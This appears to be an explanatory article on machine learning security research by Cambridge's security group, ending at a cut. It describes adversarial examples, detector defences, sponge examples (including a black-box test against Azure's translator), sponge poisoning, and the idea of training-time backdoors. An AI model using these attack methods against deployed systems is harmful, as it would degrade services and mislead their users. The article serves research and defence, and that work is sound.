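# Machine learning security research in the Cambridge Computer Laboratory's security group

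## What is the Cambridge security group, and what does it mean to attack a learning system?

The Security Group is part of the University of Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, still often called by its older name, the Computer Laboratory. Its members study how computer systems fail, especially when someone is trying to make them fail. In the late 2010s a few of them began to attack machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Ross Anderson, Cambridge's professor of security engineering, led that work until his death in March 2024. It produced papers on inputs that slow down a neural network, changes to text that readers cannot see, ways to corrupt a model during training, and what happens to models trained on the output of earlier models.

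Security research at the Laboratory is much older than this. *Ross John Anderson* (Stajano, 2025), a Royal Society memoir by one of Anderson's first students, begins its account of Anderson's Cambridge career with Roger Needham and David Wheeler, two pioneers of computer security. Needham was known for his work on cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which two machines, such as a bank card and a shop's terminal, check each other's identity. Anderson joined them as a doctoral student in 1992, aged about 35, after years in industry that included work on cash-machine security at Barclays. In his first year he served as an expert witness for bank customers who had lost money to "phantom withdrawals". The banks insisted that their systems were secure and hinted that the customers were committing fraud. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson's account of how thieves really robbed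 cash machines, established his reputation. Research on payment systems continued for decades, and he and his colleagues later published an attack that let a thief use a stolen chip card with any PIN.

The group also attacked hardware. In 1996 Anderson and Markus Kuhn showed how to get into the smartcards and secure microcontrollers of the day, and Sergei Skorobogatov, a later student, used lasers to read the memory of chips and to cause revealing faults in them. Mike Bond broke an IBM security processor that held the highest available certification for tamper resistance. Attacks of this type send a device permitted commands in a sequence that its designers did not expect. Around 2001 Anderson helped to found security economics, which starts from the observation that a system tends to stay weak when the people who could fix it do not bear the losses from its failures, as when banks can blame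 their customers for phantom withdrawals. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre followed in 2015, at first under Richard Clayton. It collects data on online crime and shares it with other researchers, more than 300 by Anderson's count in 2023.

A shared idea of security engineering connects these subjects. In *Curriculum Vitae*, a September 2023 summary of his career, Anderson defined it as building systems that remain dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance. This definition covers users, insiders and incentives as much as cryptography. Less obviously, it also covers failures that nobody intended, since error and mischance need no attacker.

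Stajano describes the group as a collection of individuals with distinct interests, and recalls that Anderson often repeated Needham's recipe of recruiting the best people and letting them work on whatever excites them. The group had no grand common project and was never an AI laboratory. The University of Cambridge's membership page lists academic staff with interests ranging from cybercrime to chip design. Machine learning was another such interest, pursued by a handful of people, several of whom were not members of the group.

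### Who did the machine learning work

Besides Anderson, the most frequent name is that of his doctoral student Ilia Shumailov. By 2021 Shumailov also had an affiliation in Toronto with Nicolas Papernot, a machine learning security specialist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute. *Ilia Shumailov*, a page on the website of Papernot's research group, CleverHans Lab, lists him as a postdoctoral fellow there. Nicholas Boucher, another of Anderson's doctoral students, led the work on attacks that exploit how computers encode text.

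Robert Mullins worked on computer architecture, the design of processors and the other hardware that programs run on. A University of Cambridge (2013) poster lists the Computer Architecture Group separately from the security group. Yiren Zhao, who was also at Cambridge when the early papers appeared, wrote most of them with Mullins, Shumailov and Anderson. Neither Zhao nor Mullins appears in the University of Cambridge's *Former members*, the security group's list of its alumni, so "the Cambridge security group's work on machine learning" is a loose but convenient label. Some of the attacks depend on knowledge from hardware design about how chips save energy, and others draw on Papernot's field.

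Affiliations also changed as people moved. From February 2021 Anderson held a chair at Edinburgh for one day a week alongside his Cambridge post. Shumailov later moved to Oxford and Zhao to Imperial College London, so by 2023 a paper by much the same people listed several more universities. The paper on model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output progressively lose rare content and then variety, has six authors. All of them except Yarin Gal of Oxford had also written a paper with Anderson and Shumailov two years before.

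### How a neural network comes to label a road sign

Take a road-sign classifier: the part of a car's software that receives a picture from the camera and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". A programmer could try to write rules for the job (eight sides, red, white letters), but snow on the sign or a branch across it would soon defeat them. A neural network replaces the rules with a very long formula. The picture goes in as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot if the picture is in black and white. The formula then works through layers of small units, and a typical unit computes

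output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the numbers that arrive from the layer before, and the w's and b are the unit's own adjustable numbers, its parameters. In words: multiply, add up, and replace a negative total with zero. That last step looks trivial, but without it any stack of layers would reduce to one big weighted sum. The final layer produces a score for each kind of sign, and the software takes the label with the highest score.

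Training is the process that sets the parameters. At the start they are random numbers and the labels are worthless. Engineers supply photographs whose correct labels they know, and the training program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the right answer. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each parameter: would a slight increase in this number make the error larger or smaller? The full list of slopes is the gradient. The program moves every parameter a little way downhill,

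θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step. Then it does the same with other photographs, over and over. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each of these many small corrections comes from a small batch of examples rather than from the whole collection.

Inference is the use of the trained network. Its parameters stay fixed while it takes in a new picture and outputs a label. Language systems work the same way, but software first splits the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and turns each token into numbers.

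The finished network contains no definition of a stop sign. A reviewer can check ordinary program code against a specification line by line, but cannot do that with a list of a million parameters. Much of what is known about how these systems fail comes from people who tried to make them fail.

### What counts as an attack

Whether the classifier is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. On his home page, Anderson blamed many poor security designs on unrealistic threat models. The possible attackers of a classifier that reads road signs differ widely in what they know and can do. A vandal with a few stickers can alter the sign but knows nothing about the software. A thief who has copied the software from a scrapped car may know every parameter but be unable to alter the picture as it passes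 from the camera to the computer. An employee of the firm that supplies the training photographs can do harm before the car is built. This is data poisoning, which means corrupting a model through its training data or training process. The employee might use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a yellow square in the corner of a sign.

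An attacker usually wants to break one of three properties that security protects. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and an attacker can break it by working out whether a particular photograph was in the training collection. Integrity means that results stay correct, and it fails when a system labels a stop sign "speed limit 50". Availability means that the service keeps working, and it fails when a correct label arrives after the car has crossed the junction. Stajano notes that Anderson's undergraduate course taught that integrity and availability matter more in practice than confidentiality. This is clearly true for a car, because the label of a road sign rarely needs to be secret.

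The boundaries are not always sharp. If poisoned training data make the classifier so inaccurate that the manufacturer switches it off, the results were wrong, but the driver notices the loss of the feature. In *Sponge Examples*, a paper on inputs that increase a network's running time and energy use, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) accepted that such poisoning could count in some contexts as an attack on availability. They distinguished their own attacks from it because theirs do not alter the training data.

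The standard attack on integrity uses an adversarial example, an input crafted to make a trained model give a wrong or harmful result. In the best-known cases the altered picture looks unchanged to a person. A simplified model suggests how this is possible. It scores a picture of 10,000 dots by adding up their brightness values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each dot's brightness by 0.01 is too little to notice. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.05. If an attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the score moves by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, a hundred times as far. Real networks are not plain weighted sums, so this is only a sketch, but it shows why an attacker can greatly change the result by slightly changing very many dots.

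How the attacker finds the right direction to change each dot depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the model's structure and parameters, so they can reuse the mathematics of training to adjust the picture and increase the loss, instead of adjusting the parameters to reduce it.

In a black-box attack, the attackers have no such knowledge. If they can submit pictures and see the classifier's confidence in its answer, they can estimate the gradient by brightening one dot slightly, submitting the picture, noting how the confidence changes, then restoring the dot and repeating the process with the next. For the picture above, one full estimate takes about 10,000 queries, so a query limit is a real obstacle to this method.

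An easier attack relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on others. The attacker trains their own road-sign classifier, uses full knowledge of its parameters to make an adversarial picture, and tries that picture on the car. The attack may fail, but models that learn the same task from similar photographs often come to depend on similar patterns. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore protects it less than one might hope.

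The threat model in Shumailov and Zhao's paper illustrates these distinctions. The attacker can submit any number of inputs to the target but cannot reprogram the hardware or change its configuration. The paper considers a white-box attacker, a black-box attacker who can query the target and measure how long it takes or how much energy it uses, and a "blind" attacker who can do neither and has to rely on inputs found elsewhere also working on the target. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a later survey of attacks on speed and energy use, keeps the basic division, sorting attacks made at inference into white-box and black-box according to what the attacker knows of the model.

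### The main papers

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2019), by Zhao, Shumailov, Mullins and Anderson, is about networks that engineers have shrunk to fit small devices. *Sponge Examples* followed in 2020. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), by Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues, is about the order in which a network meets its training examples. *Bad Characters* (2021), by Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, is about language systems and changes to a text's encoding that leave its appearance on screen the same. *Trojan Source* (2021), by Boucher and Anderson, applies similar encoding tricks outside machine learning, to the source code of programs. A human reviewer then reads the code differently from the compiler, the software that translates it for the machine. *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, is the paper on model collapse,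 and a version of it appeared in *Nature* after Anderson's death.

In the table "Toronto" includes the Vector Institute, and Anderson's part-time post at Edinburgh is left aside.

| Year | Paper | What fails or comes under attack | Property at stake | Authors' institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zhao and colleagues, *To Compress or Not to Compress* | Compressed image classifiers | Integrity | Cambridge |
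| 2020 | Shumailov and colleagues, *Sponge Examples* | Speed and energy use at inference | Availability | Cambridge, Toronto |
| 2021 | Shumailov and colleagues, *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* | The training process | Integrity, arguably availability | Cambridge, Toronto |
| 2021 | Boucher and colleagues, *Bad Characters* | Language systems such as translators and content filters | Chiefly integrity | Cambridge, Toronto |
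| 2021 | Boucher and Anderson, *Trojan Source* | Human review of source code | Integrity | Cambridge |
| 2023 | Shumailov and colleagues, *The Curse of Recursion* | Models trained on other models' output, with no attacker needed | Integrity | Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London, Toronto |

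## How did a computer security group come to work on neural networks?

The group worked on signals for about two decades before it worked on neural networks. Anderson listed the neural network papers on his home page under "Machine learning and signal processing". The same list includes a way for software to control a computer's stray electromagnetic emissions, and a 1997 attack on the hidden marks meant to limit the copying of music and films.

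Many of the projects on that list concern side channels. A side channel is a leak of information through a device's physical behaviour, such as its sound, timing or power use, rather than its intended output. Smartphones created new side channels, and *Pushing the limits*, a 2020 post on the group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, recounts the group's work on them. In 2013 the group used a phone's camera to measure how the phone moved while its owner typed, and recovered PINs from the movement. Later it recovered text from the timing of the signals that interrupt a phone's processor. It then studied the sound a finger makes on the screen.

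### Learning to hear a PIN

*Hearing your touch* (2019) showed that an app with permission to use a phone's microphones can work out what the owner is typing. Shumailov and Anderson wrote the paper with Laurent Simon and Jeff Yan, who both also took their doctorates under Anderson. A tap makes the screen vibrate, and the vibrations differ slightly depending on where the finger lands. They also reach the phone's two microphones at slightly different times. The researchers trained a program on labelled recordings to match sounds to keys. The program used linear discriminant analysis, not a neural network. This classical statistical method looks for the weighted sums of measurements that best separate one class from another.

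The team recorded 45 volunteers typing on two Nexus 5 phones and a Nexus 9 tablet in a reading room, a library and a common room with a coffee machine, all with the windows open. Using both microphones, the classifier identified about 65% of single digits on the first guess, against 11% by chance. In its comparison with earlier attacks, the paper reports a success rate of 53% within ten guesses and 61% within twenty on a set of 200 four-digit PINs. The PINs used only nine digits, giving 6,561 possibilities, so twenty random guesses would succeed about 0.3% of the time. The paper's figures are inconsistent (its conclusion reports 146 of 200 after ten guesses, or 73%), but all are far above chance. The attack also worked on people whose taps were not in the training data, though accuracy varied widely between people. The attacker needed recordings from the same model of phone.

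*SoK* (2023), a survey of acoustic side channels that Yan co-wrote, credits the paper with the first purely acoustic passive attack on a touchscreen.

In *Hey Alexa what did I just type?* (2020), Zarandy, Shumailov and Anderson, all at the Computer Laboratory, asked whether a smart speaker could pick up the same taps from outside the phone. Commercial speakers do not give outsiders their raw audio, so the team used a ring of six similar microphones. The pandemic stopped their user study, and most of the data came from three people, all researchers or their relatives. They recovered up to 15% of five-digit PINs within ten guesses. At 30 cm they detected fewer than 60% of taps and judged the attack hardly feasible. This time they also tried neural networks, which were slightly better at detecting taps, but the older statistical method was better at identifying the key.

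### Does an attack survive when a network is compressed?

By then the group was also attacking learned classifiers, partly because of funding. Anderson explained in a 2021 talk, *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, that Bosch, which makes car parts including machine vision systems, funded Shumailov's research. Since 2012 neural networks had recognised images far better than any other method, but adversarial examples could fool them. The other reason was that Zhao and Mullins, colleagues down the corridor, had worked with collaborators in China to build Mayo, a tool for shrinking networks to fit small, low-power devices.

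Zhao, Shumailov and two colleagues, all at the Computer Laboratory, used that tool in *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2018) to study whether an attack developed on a compressed network would also work on the full version. For example, a firm might sell cheap cameras that contain a compressed copy of a network, while a government buys more expensive equipment built on the full version. An intelligence agency could then buy the cheap camera, learn to fool it, and try the same trick on the government's equipment. The paper appeared at a conference the next year.

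The study covered two kinds of compression. Pruning removes the parameters that matter least. In its simplest form it picks a threshold α and sets every smaller parameter to zero:

w′ = 0 if |w| < α, and otherwise w′ = w

Zhao and colleagues used a refinement that lets a parameter return if later training makes it large again. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits than the usual 32. A four-bit number can take only 16 values.

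They tested the adversarial examples in three ways: on the compressed network used to make them, on a compressed copy after making them on the full network, and on the full network after making them on a compressed copy. They used two small networks, one that read handwritten digits and one that sorted small photographs into ten categories. Two of the three attacks follow the gradient repeatedly, whereas the simplified 10,000-dot example followed it for a single step. The third, DeepFool, repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary between two labels is and moves the picture towards it, which usually changes the picture less than the other two attacks do.

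Most of the attacks transferred. Moderate pruning made little difference, probably because it leaves the patterns the network relies on largely intact. Attacks failed to transfer from a pruned copy to the full network only when severe pruning had made the copy too inaccurate to sell. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion states the reverse, but the results section is clear.) Quantisation had almost no effect above eight bits. At four bits the attacks transferred somewhat less well, because the format caps large values and attackers often depend on driving a few values very high.

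Other researchers' results complicate these findings. *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems* (2018), released some months earlier, found that attacks succeeded less often as compression increased. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, calls some of the later experiments contradictory. Part of the disagreement may be due to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer help an attacker find pictures that fool it, although such pictures still exist. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) reports that Galloway and colleagues found this effect in networks quantised to single bits. It also points out that the Cambridge study tried only a few attacks, all based on gradients. The practical warning that manufacturers should not assume shipping a compressed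 copy protects the original is better supported than any general rule about compression.

### The Taboo Trap

If attacks spread so easily between related devices, a manufacturer needs a defence that the cheapest device can run. The next project grew out of the compression work, according to Anderson's list of papers. Shumailov, Mullins, Zhao and Anderson, all at the Computer Laboratory, worked together again on *The Taboo Trap* (2018). They trained a network so that an attack would tend to set off an alarm, rather than trying to make the network immune to adversarial examples.

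The method works on activations, the numbers that the units inside a network produce as they process an input. It has four steps.

1. Run the training examples through an ordinary trained network and record the highest activation in each layer for each example.
2. From these records, choose a limit for each layer.
3. Train the network further, with a penalty for activations above the limits. The quantity to reduce becomes the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts.
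4. In use, compare every activation with its limit, and raise an alarm if any is too high.

After step 3, normal pictures rarely exceed the limits, and the team kept false alarms below 1%. The matched changes in an adversarial picture often make the activations of some units unusually high.

The Taboo Trap's check adds almost no computation when the device is in use. The network has to compute its activations anyway, so the device only compares numbers it already has. On the digit-reading network, a rival detector called MagNet needed about 20% more multiplications than the original network. Two versions of another, SafetyNet, needed more than 20 times as many as the original network. The Taboo Trap needed no extra multiplications. Its extra computation was in training, which happens once at the factory.

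Detection rates depended heavily on the attack. The table shows the share of successful adversarial pictures that set off the alarm in tests by Shumailov and colleagues. LeNet5 reads handwritten digits, and M-CifarNet and ResNet18 classify small photographs.

| Attack | LeNet5 | M-CifarNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient, faint change | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| One step along the gradient, coarse change | 88% | 64% | 92% |
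| Many steps along the gradient | 63–64% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool | 7–14% | 3% | 2–5% |

The paper concedes that attacks which refine a picture step by step can break the defence, and says that it aims only to stop attacks that take little computation and are carried out at scale. But the first row of the table shows a weakness even against those. An attack using a single faint step, which takes about as little computation as an attack can, cut M-CifarNet's accuracy to 4%, and the alarm caught only 4% of the pictures that fooled the network.

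An attacker who knows about the trap and its limits can search for a picture that gets the wrong label while keeping every activation below its limit. If they don't know the limits, they can try to infer them by submitting many inputs and watching which ones raise the alarm. The paper addressed this by making the limits changeable.

### A secret key for each model

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If the key is lost, the owner can then change it without redesigning the system. The Taboo Trap paper proposed treating the choice of limits as the key. A vendor could sell one version to households and another to industry, and an attack developed on the household version should then fail on the industrial one.

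In *Sitatapatra* (2019), Shumailov, Zhao, Mullins and Anderson built a system around this idea with Xitong Gao of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology and Cheng-Zhong Xu of the University of Macau. Their leading example was a security camera in a bank vault. A thief cannot experiment with that camera, but can buy a cheap home camera that contains the same neural network.

In Sitatapatra, part of the key is an inequality that the activations must satisfy. One test key was 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, where x is an activation. Activations are never negative, so this rule keeps them below about 0.28. Another key, 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3, lets them rise to about 10.9. Two networks trained under these different rules have different parameters, and the first may flag a picture that the second does not. The key also generates random scaling numbers inside the network, which make the two networks differ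 more. These measures increased computation by between 0.6% and 7.5%.

Giving networks different keys did much to block the transfer of DeepFool's adversarial pictures with M-CifarNet. The target's accuracy fell to 27% when the pictures came from an ordinary network trained from a different random start, but stayed at 76% when the networks had different keys. With ResNet18, accuracy was higher without keys (88%) than with them (77%). The paper also claims that ResNet18's alarm detected more than 95% of all adversarial pictures, but its measurements support this only for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The alarm detected 7–8% of DeepFool's pictures and at most about 1% of those from the many-step gradient attack.

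The team also used the keys to find the source of an attack, which cryptographers call traitor tracing. Adversarial pictures carried traces of the key of the network that produced them, so the team trained a classifier to identify that network. Among four keys, the classifier was right 72% of the time for one type of attack and 40% for a mixture of three, compared with 25% for guessing.

The scheme draws on Kerckhoffs, but its keys are much weaker than cryptographic ones. A computer can generate a random encryption key almost instantly, and a key that differs by one digit will not decrypt the data. Here each new key requires training another network, and attacks made under one key can work against a network with a similar key. For example, the rule 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 caps activations at about 0.22, close to the first key's 0.28, and attacks made under it carried over almost unchanged. The paper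 therefore suggests a separate key for each bank but only a few dozen for a mass-market product. An attacker who gets hold of a protected device can still learn to fool that device, as the paper acknowledges.

### How detectors of this kind fared

Other groups had similar ideas. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) describes a network with a planted weakness, or trapdoor. An attacker who follows the gradient tends to end up at the trapdoor, and the defender recognises the pattern of activations it produces. In 2020 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini broke the first version, reducing its detection rate to zero without making larger changes to the pictures, and its designers revised it. The same year Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues got past thirteen published defences, some of them detectors, by designing an attack for each one. Neither study tested the Taboo Trap, but its detection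 rates came from standard attacks that were not designed to evade it, and both studies show that high rates against such attacks mean little.

*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) was the next stage of the Cambridge work, according to Anderson's talk, and covered both detection and the supply of keys. Anderson also notes in the talk that an alarm built in during training is no help if the attacker can interfere with the training, whatever key is chosen.

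### Agents and three-dimensional objects

The same researchers tried attacks on other kinds of network. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and reward, for example by playing a game. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues worked with Han Cui of Bristol and Gao in Shenzhen on *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019). They watched an agent play, trained a model to predict its next actions, and used that model to make adversarial inputs without knowing how the agent itself worked. The inputs could make an agent misbehave after a chosen delay. But they often did only slightly better than random noise, and the paper criticises earlier studies for not making that comparison.

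In *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs* (2020), Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, including Mullins and Anderson at the Computer Laboratory, turned to networks that recognise an object from a cloud of points in three-dimensional space, a type of data used in self-driving cars. Earlier attacks moved many points, which is hard to do in the physical world. They showed that changing a single point spoiled the prediction in 12–80% of cases, depending on the test, and changing ten raised this to 37–95%.

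## How can an input make a neural network slow or power-hungry?

In 2020 many of the same researchers turned from attacks that try to make a network give a wrong answer to attacks on its availability. They looked for inputs that maximise a network's running time or energy use, and called them sponge examples because they soak up energy. Shumailov, Zhao, Mullins, Anderson and Daniel Bates did the work at Cambridge with Papernot in Toronto. The final paper appeared at a European security conference in 2021.

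The attack by Shumailov and colleagues relies on the fact that two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of work from a network. They call the difference between the average case and the worst case the energy gap. Engineers often widen this gap when they make a system more efficient, because they add shortcuts that work for typical inputs but may not work for unusual ones. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper compared the effect to people pausing or stumbling when asked a hard question.

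### More steps, or fewer shortcuts

The energy a chip uses is its power multiplied by the time it runs:

E = (P_static + αCV²f) × t

Here P_static is the power the chip draws even when idle, and t is the running time. The term αCV²f is the extra power it draws when working, where α is the share of the circuit that is active, C is the electrical capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Someone who can only send inputs can increase t by making the network go through more steps, and α by giving the chip less work to skip, but has no direct control over the voltage or the clock. Attacks on language models mostly increase t, and attacks on image classifiers mostly increase α.

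The program that splits text into tokens for a language model has a fixed dictionary. It usually gives a common word one token and breaks an unfamiliar word into fragments from the dictionary. Shumailov and colleagues use the example of "Athazagoraphobia", the fear of being forgotten, which takes 4 tokens: "ath", "az", "agor" and "aphobia". With one typing mistake, "Athazagoraphpbia" takes 7. The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" takes 16, one for each character. All three are 16 characters long, so a limit on the number of characters would treat them alike.

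The output can add even more work. A translation model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it takes into account the whole input and everything it has written so far. It stops only when it produces a token that marks the end of the sentence, and a strange input can delay that for a long time. For a rough idea of the effect, suppose that each step costs one unit of work for every token already there. With n input tokens and m output tokens, the total is

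work = mn + m(m − 1)/2

This comes to 30 units for 4 input tokens and 5 output tokens, and 2,730 units, or 91 times as much, for 16 input tokens and 60 output tokens, although both inputs may have the same number of characters. A real model also does a fixed amount of work per token, so the true increase would be smaller, but the amount of computation still grows faster than the length of the text.

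Most image classifiers do not have this weakness, because software crops or scales every picture to the same size and the network runs through the same layers once. But the number of units that replace a negative total with zero varies from picture to picture. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications and compress the zeros instead of moving them to and from memory. Moving less data can save a lot of energy: the team's simulated chip used 1,950 picojoules to fetch one number from main memory and 3.7 to multiply two numbers. A picture that produces fewer zeros inside the network therefore makes these chips use more energy.

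### How the search works

For both the white-box attacker and the black-box attacker who can take measurements, the team used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on breeding. For text it works like this:

1. Generate a pool of random strings, all of the same length.
2. Run each string through the model and record its cost. An attacker who knows the parameters can estimate the number of operations, and one who does not can measure time or energy.
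3. Keep the most expensive tenth.
4. Make new strings by joining the left half of one survivor to the right half of another, and change some parts at random. Then go back to step 2.

The team used pools of up to 1,000 strings, and in most tests the running time or energy use levelled off within about 100 rounds. The search soon began putting backslashes between characters, which broke words into smaller tokens. But when it joined two halves, two ordinary characters sometimes ended up side by side and formed a longer token. The researchers reduced this problem by swapping the two halves at random.

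For pictures, an attacker who knows the parameters can also follow the gradient. The team used a standard optimisation method called L-BFGS to minimise

−Σ ‖a_l‖₂

where a_l is the list of activations in layer l, and ‖a_l‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Because of the minus sign, minimising this quantity makes the activations as large as possible across all layers at once. This method does not work directly on text, because nobody can change a letter by a tiny amount.

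The blind attacker cannot search the target at all and has to reuse sponge examples made on another model.

### How much the networks slowed down

The table gives some of the results for attackers who know the parameters. Each figure compares the time or energy that an attacker's input takes with what ordinary text of the same length takes, measured on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs many neural networks.

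| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 15 | 1.06× | 1.11× | 0.92× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 15 | 3.15× | 8.89× | 5.51× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.50× | 26.64× | 20.56× |
| English to French | 15 | 2.72× | 4.32× | 3.89× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.36× | 30.81× | 26.49× |
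| English to Russian | 15 | 2.76× | 26.43× | 22.85× |

The English to German translator normally used about 28 joules and took about 0.27 seconds. On sponge examples, it used 875 joules and took more than 7 seconds. The size of the effect depended heavily on the task. Sponge examples hardly affected the grammar test, and the English to French translator was much less vulnerable than the other translators in the table. The equipment also mattered. In some tests, results from two similarly configured servers differed by up to a factor of ten.

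Random text alone often took a lot of energy to process, because it too breaks into many tokens. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to barrage jamming, in which someone blocks a radio signal with plain noise. Sponge examples made on an older English to German model multiplied that model's GPU energy use by about 41, but multiplied energy use on three other translators by only 1.75 to 2.81. Random text multiplied it by 1.36 to 2.76 on the same three translators. The two tests are not exactly alike, but a blind attacker seems to gain little from using a carefully made sponge example instead of random text.

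Energy use rose much less in image classifiers, by only 1 to 3%. These figures come from a simulated chip, because the differences were too small to measure reliably on a GPU. One reason for the small rise is that skipping zeros saves little energy on ordinary pictures. It cut the simulated energy use of ResNet-18, a standard network, by about 13%, so an attack that undid this saving completely would add only 15%. The best sponge images undid about a fifth of the saving.

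In their conference slides, Shumailov and colleagues go further and claim that for some image tasks the attack cancelled all the benefit of the special hardware. The paper's energy figures do not support this, because in every network the simulated chip still used at least 10% less energy with its shortcuts than without them.

### Where "10 to 200" comes from

People also quote a larger figure from the first version of the paper, which Shumailov and colleagues released in June 2020. Its abstract says that the attack increases energy consumption "by a factor of 10 to 200". The blog post's claim of a slowdown of "over 100 times" dates from the same time. The final paper gives a factor of about 30.

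Most of the difference comes from the estimated energy for ordinary text, which rose far more between versions than the estimate for sponge examples. In the first version, the simulated chip used 4.30 millijoules on an ordinary 15-character input in the grammar test and 87.11 on a sponge example, a factor of 20. In the final version, whose figures are the ones to use, it used 504.93 and 583.56, a factor of 1.16. The first version already gave a reason to doubt the larger factor, since its GPU took only 1.23 times as long in that test. The range in its abstract also never applied to image classifiers, although the same sentence mentions vision models. Their energy use rose by only a few per cent in that version too.

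### The test on Microsoft's translator

The team also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft Azure's translator, without knowing anything about the model behind it. They fixed the input at 50 characters and ran the genetic search four times, with 500 strings and 50 rounds each time, guided only by response time. Including preliminary tests, they sent about 200,000 queries. Ordinary text took about 1 millisecond on average. The slowest sponge examples took about 6 seconds, 6,000 times as long, and some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

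This factor of 6,000 needs careful interpretation because it compares the worst attack with an average input. The baseline of 1 millisecond is also very fast compared with the team's own GPU, on which the translators needed roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for an ordinary sentence of only 15 characters. Azure may have had much faster equipment or returned stored answers to some queries. The researchers suspected stored answers, because strings that had been slow became fast when they sent them again. The delay of 6 seconds is close to the 7 seconds they measured in the laboratory, so the factor is much larger on Azure mainly because the baseline was faster. They could not measure how much energy Microsoft's servers used.

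The attack is still a practical concern. An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a server with so much traffic that other people cannot use it. This attack instead uses short, valid requests that each create a lot of work, so limiting the number of requests offers less protection. Cloud companies often charge per query rather than for the energy used, in which case the attacker pays the normal price and the company bears the extra cost.

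The researchers tried to limit the harm from their test. They paid for the service, ran the test at night in the data centre's time zone, and sent one string at a time, using far less than the 10,000 characters that Azure accepts in one request. They notified Microsoft, which had supported the research with a gift, and shared a draft of the paper with the Azure team. They and Microsoft then added sponge examples to the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

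### Stopping an expensive request

They propose a simple defence. Before releasing a model, its owner measures the time or energy that ordinary inputs need and sets a cut-off. If a request exceeds it, the system stops and returns an error. For the English-to-German translator, a one-second cut-off would allow the usual 0.27-second translation and stop the 7-second one. An attacker could still send inputs that take just under a second, but the cut-off limits the slowdown to about a factor of four.

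The owner still has to decide where to put the cut-off, and a strict one will reject some honest users, because rare names and technical terms also break into many tokens. A cut-off can protect a phone's battery or a translation server reasonably well, but it does much less for a car that has to recognise a pedestrian, because an error message at the deadline is itself a failure. Shumailov and colleagues say such a system must be fast enough even in the worst case or have a safe fallback. They cite draft safety standards under which a confused self-driving car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver.

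Other defences have had little success. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, the 2025 survey by researchers in Rennes, Abu Dhabi and Oran, describes one study that tried limits on activations, training on attack examples, and compression. None helped much without making the network less accurate. The survey found only one purpose-built defence, which its designers had shown to work against one particular attack. For text, the survey suggests checking inputs for suspicious characters or an unusual share of unknown tokens. Such checks could also help against invisible characters, which can slow a model down too.

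### Making every input expensive

A sponge example affects only one request, so the attacker has to keep sending more. An Italian team, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), avoided this in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* by tampering with the network's training. In their scenario, a customer pays another firm to train a network. The firm returns one that classifies pictures accurately, and so passes the customer's tests, but uses more energy on every picture.

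During training, the attacker minimises

Σ_D L − λ Σ_P E

where L is the ordinary loss over the whole training collection D, and E measures energy use on a small part P of that collection. The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to wasting energy. The attacker only has to interfere with some of the training steps, so one dishonest participant could also try this when many people train a model together.

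Cinà and colleagues replaced the Cambridge formula for E because it rewards large activations rather than many nonzero ones. Suppose a layer has two units. Activations of 3 and 0 score 3 under the Cambridge formula, while activations of 1 and 1 score only about 1.4, even though the second pair has no zeros for the chip to skip. The new formula adds up a²/(a² + σ) for each activation a, where σ is a very small number. If σ is 0.0001, an activation of 0.1 counts as 0.99 and an activation of zero counts as 0. The sum is therefore close to the number of nonzero activations.

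They report that the attack could remove almost all the benefit of chips that skip zeros. Reversing the same formula could also reduce a poisoned network's energy use, but they warn that this repair may cost too much for most users.

### Plain pictures do nearly as well

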